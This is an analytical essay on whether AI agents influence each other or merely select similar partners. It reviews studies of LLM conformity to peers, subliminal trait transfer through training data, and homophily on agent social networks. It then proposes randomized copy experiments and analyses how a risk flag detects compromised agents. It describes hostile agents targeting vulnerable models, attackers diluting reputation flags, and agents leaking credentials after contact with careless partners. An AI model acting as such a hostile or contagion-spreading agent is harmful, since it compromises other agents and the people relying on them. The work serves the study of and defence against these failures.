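Influence also depends on whom the agent takes its peers to be. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions from nine sets of tasks, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label. The rate was 16.7% when the peers supposedly belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they supposedly belonged to another. Even when the groups were meaningless, blue and green, the models switched to the other colour's answer only 4.2% of the time. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the rate without labels fell to 6.7%, and most of the differences between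 groups became too small to detect.

Controlling for similarity is harder if agents are influenced more by agents from their own model family. A researcher who compares only pairs from the same family, so that a difference in family can't explain the results, will measure influence where it is strongest. Her estimate will then be too high for pairs from different families. The evidence that agents favour their own family is mixed. Models followed peers labelled as another family significantly less than unlabelled peers, but the increase for peers labelled as their own family could have been due to chance.

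The peers in these experiments were lines of text, which made it easy to vary their answers while keeping everything else the same. But the models answered with the peers' views still in their context, so the results don't show whether an agent would keep making the mistake once those views were removed.

### Traits that pass through training data

In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the original experiments, by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists developed the same preference. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

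Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much a common base matters, using small models whose training histories are public. They trained students on numbers generated by a teacher biased toward an animal, and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control did. The last column gives the typical increase in the probability of naming that animal, for those students only.

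| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common base isn't strictly necessary, since even the 14% is over three times what chance would normally produce. But transfer was far more reliable and much stronger within one model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a teacher's preference acts much like a constant push on the model's internal activity. The push leaves faint traces in the numbers, and a student with the same internals can match those traces by learning the same push. In a different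 model, the same traces mostly correspond to something else.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile. In one test, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when its instructions matched those used in training, but 12.9% of the time with no instructions. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. The effect vanished when the researchers adjusted all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when adjusting all the weights of a small model, so the add-on isn't always essential.

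Subliminal learning requires training, and reading a message doesn't normally change an agent's weights. Tracing it therefore requires records of which model's output a developer used to train another model, which a message log won't contain. If two models linked in this way have a common base, they are alike from the start, but the common base also makes transfer between them easier, so it doesn't rule out contagion. Reading the training data may not reveal the transfer either. In Tang and colleagues' tests on one family of models, lists that kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer, and a reader wouldn't notice a trait such as a love of owls in those lists.

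### How much of the hidden trait is in the log?

An operator can record an agent's base model, instructions, memory and tools. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, changed these one at a time in thirteen agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. Changing only the file that describes an agent's personality changed the average length of its posts and comments from 9 words to 261. Changing only the base model changed the average from 92 words to 216. Each setting was tested on only one agent, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the settings evidently had a large effect, and all of them were recorded.

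The settings may still miss what brings agents together. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents with different personalities talk to whomever they liked, and ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. In every run, the agents began by contacting many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Pairs that recurred in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as expected from the agents' general sociability.

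What two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact predicted, to some extent, whether their tie would last, but similarity in their personalities did not. Pairs whose emotional tone in those hours was both similar and unusually strong were 1.24 times as likely as the average pair to form a lasting tie. A researcher who controlled only for the agents' settings would miss this kind of selection. To account for it, she would need the text of their first conversations, or readings of the models' internal activity like those that Alisch and colleagues used.

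Alisch and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents did favour partners like themselves. Those agents picked from a list that described each candidate, so homophily among agents may depend partly on what a platform shows them about one another.

Memory is another part of the trait, and it changes with every conversation. When Alisch and colleagues gave agents the memory of an agent with an authoritarian personality, their answers to personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards that agent's answers. All twenty recipients got their memories from the same unusual agent, so the 60% may not hold for memories from other agents. But a log of an agent's original settings clearly doesn't capture the whole trait.

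A complete record would solve the problem that the two-type population illustrates. If the members of that population were agents, and each agent's type were its recorded base model, an analyst could compare agents of the same type, and the misleading ratio of 1.54 would fall to 1. But on an open network, each operator usually has complete records only for her own agents.

### Selection and influence on agent social networks

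Researchers who study AI agents on public platforms have to work with what the agents post, and they face the same confounding problem as researchers who study people. In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) tried to separate selection from influence on Chirper.ai, a platform like X where every account is a chatbot. They collected a year of data on about 70,000 agents, starting in May 2023, and analysed around 20,000 of them. A language model scored each agent's weekly posts from 0 (most masculine wording) to 100 (most feminine).

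Agents consistently followed others with similar scores. To measure selection, Fadaei and colleagues estimated how a difference in scores affected the odds that one agent would start following another. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation lowered the odds by 17.5%. To measure influence, they used the regression

*X*ᵢ(*t*) − *X*ᵢ(*t*−1) = φ*X*ᵢ(*t*−1) + γ*N*ᵢ(*t*−1) + αᵢ + τ(*t*) + error.

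Here *X*ᵢ is agent *i*'s score, *N*ᵢ is the average score of the agents it follows, αᵢ is the agent's own baseline, and τ(*t*) accounts for anything that affects all agents equally in a given week. The influence estimate γ was clearly positive only in weeks 33 to 48.

Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first chose similar agents to follow and later became more like them. That may be right, but the regression can't rule out a hidden cause that changes over time and affects some agents more than others. The platform ran its agents on several base models. If agents on the same model tended to follow each other, an update to that model would have moved their scores together.

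The agents' model changed at least once, around July 2023, which Fadaei and colleagues list as a limitation. The change came about five months before the influence appeared, so it is unlikely to have caused it. But it fell in weeks 9 to 16, when the preference for similar agents stopped being detectable, and it may be as good an explanation for that as the growth of the network. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which also used data from Chirper.ai, reports evidence consistent with influence but notes that influence is hard to distinguish from similarity that existed at the start.

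Studies of Moltbook suggest that agents affect each other briefly, if at all. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found more conflict in threads that began with hostile posts. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but only 29.7% of replies to negative content were negative. The share among all comments was 19.6%, so the association is modest. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents interacted a great deal without lasting changes in what they wrote.

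These findings are compatible, since a hostile post could make one thread more hostile and have no effect the next day. But the replies in a thread also share its topic. An argument about deleting agents may attract angry replies even if it begins politely, so even the effect within a thread may not be contagion.

### Identical copies and random partners

An operator who wants to know whether careless partners make her agent careless doesn't have to rely on such data. She can run an experiment that nobody could run on people:

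1. She saves the agent's complete state, including its base model, instructions, memory and tools.
2. She makes 2,000 identical copies and puts each in its own sandbox, a closed environment with no shared files or web pages.
3. A random draw gives 1,000 copies a careless partner, which mishandles test passwords while they work together. The other 1,000 get a careful partner, which does the same work properly.
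4. Each pair exchanges the same number of messages on the same task.
5. She removes the partners and gives every copy a new task to do alone. It includes a chance to leak a fake password.
6. Someone who doesn't know which partner each copy had counts the leaks.

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 copies with careless partners leak, compared with 20 of the 1,000 others. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 5.7. Homophily can't explain the difference, because the copies started out identical and were assigned partners at random. Separate sandboxes rule out a shared web page as the cause. Copies of one agent still behave somewhat differently, because language models generate text partly at random, but most of that variation averages out in groups this large.

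Researchers have already used the parts of this design. Alisch and colleagues saved copies of their agents at fixed times and tested the copies elsewhere, so that the tests would not disturb the running world. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) measured models' traits before and after games that gave some models malicious instructions and others benevolent ones.

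To find where the effect is stored, the operator could change the fifth step slightly by erasing memories of past partners from half the copies. If only the copies that kept those memories still leak more, the effect is stored in memory, and she can repair an affected agent by cleaning its memory.

She can also investigate a single incident. If she saved A's state just before it leaked the password, she can replay that moment 100 times with B's message and 100 times without it. If A leaks the password in 40 of the replays with the message and 3 of those without it, the message raised the chance of a leak from 3% to 40%. Nobody can rerun Amir's summer to see what would have happened if Carl had not been shot. The replay is reliable, though, only if the same version of the base model is available and A's tools respond as they did at the time.

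The results apply to the agent, partners and tasks in the test. Outside the test, agents choose many of their partners, and they may be influenced more by the ones they choose. An agent that resists one careless partner for an hour might also give in to five of them over a month. The operator could test that too, but she can't test every combination.

### When a hostile agent chooses its contacts

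An agent's owner can register a new identity in moments, while a person's life history takes years to build. A list of known bad agents may therefore contain mostly abandoned identities. Good reputations are also cheap. Zhang and colleagues report that, on the three blockchains with public ratings of agents, a single top rating was enough to raise the typical rated agent's score above 90. Submitting that rating cost about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

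Attackers also choose their targets. An attacker who knows which base models are most vulnerable will contact agents that run on them. Those agents may then fail more often than others even if this attacker's messages have no effect, because they are also more vulnerable to other attackers. The tie between attacker and agent therefore depends on the agent's own weakness, as in latent homophily. Choosing targets at random removes this bias in an experiment, but it remains in a message log because the attackers chose whom to contact.

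A hostile agent can contact honest agents just to make them look risky. If a risk score counts every message from a known bad agent, that agent can raise the scores of 10,000 others by writing to them. Zhang and colleagues deal with a version of this in their payment system, where a hostile buyer can route payments through honest agents and then leave bad feedback, which uses up the trust those agents had extended to one another. Their rules make the attack costly. If a payment can pass along at most four ties, each dollar that attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars' worth of trust between them. A score based on ordinary messages lacks this protection, because a message costs almost nothing to send.

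An operator could protect honest agents by counting only the contacts they began or answered, but she shouldn't ignore the others, because an agent can be infected by a message it never answers. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent receives from what influences it, since agents give most of their attention to a few sources. An unwanted message from a hostile agent is a good reason to check whether the recipient was affected, but it shouldn't count against the recipient's reputation.

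Findings about agents also go out of date faster than findings about people, because when a developer replaces a base model, every agent that runs on it may change on the same day. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that goals spread much more easily with some models than with others, so an operator would have to repeat the random-partner test after each replacement.

### One bad partner among a million agents

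Even a strong association may not help much in finding compromised agents. Suppose attackers have compromised 0.1% of the agents in a network of a million. Of the compromised agents, 40% have a known bad partner, compared with 2% of the rest.

| | Known bad partner | No known bad partner | All agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not compromised | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
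| Total | 20,380 | 979,620 | 1,000,000 |
| Share compromised | 1.96% | 0.06% | 0.1% |

An agent with a known bad partner is about twenty times as likely to be compromised as the average agent. Yet flagging every such agent would miss 60% of the compromised ones, and only 2% of the flagged agents would be compromised. Shutting down every flagged agent would stop about 50 clean agents for each compromised one, so it does more good than harm only if the benefit of stopping one compromised agent outweighs the harm of stopping those 50.

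The flag is more useful for deciding which agents to examine first. Suppose a scan of an agent's own log detects 90% of compromised agents and gives a false positive for 1% of clean ones, regardless of their partners. Scanning only the flagged agents would detect 360 compromised agents and produce about 200 false positives, so 64% of the positive results would be correct. Scanning all one million agents would detect 900 but produce 9,990 false positives, so only 8% of the positive results would be correct. The operator would still need to check unflagged agents at random to estimate how many compromised ones the flag misses, and a check of 10,000 would find about six.

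Attackers can also make the flag less informative without compromising more agents. If one known bad agent writes to another 100,000 clean agents, the number of flagged agents rises to 120,380 and the share of them that are compromised falls to 0.33%. If attackers instead give their agents new identities, so that only 5% of compromised agents have a known bad partner, the share falls to 0.25%. In both cases, being flagged raises an agent's estimated risk only about threefold.

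### Human users can't be copied or reset

Data on people who use AI services has much the same confounding problem as police data. Suppose two users share files, and both ask a chatbot to write scam messages. One may have taught the other, they may work for the same gang, or both may have read the same online post. The company records what they typed, but not their aims or what they do elsewhere.

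The company can replay a user's messages to a copy of the chatbot to see how it might have answered differently, but the replay can't show what the user would have typed without the friend. The company also can't restore users to an earlier state. Deleting a conversation removes it from the chatbot's memory, but the user still knows any trick they learned from it.

It would be wrong for a company to assign users to scammers at random, but it can run milder experiments. For example, it could switch on a feature that shows colleagues each other's prompts for a randomly chosen half of its business customers. Comparing the two halves would show whether people copy ordinary habits from colleagues. The company would learn little about whether people copy crimes, because crimes are rarer and people have more reason to hide them.

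Many agents also act on behalf of a user, and it is easy to blame the user for what the agent did. Suppose an agent leaks a customer's data when a replay includes a stranger's message, but hardly ever when the replay omits that message and keeps the user's instructions. Those instructions were then not enough to cause the leak, so the company can clean the agent's memory and leave the user's account open.
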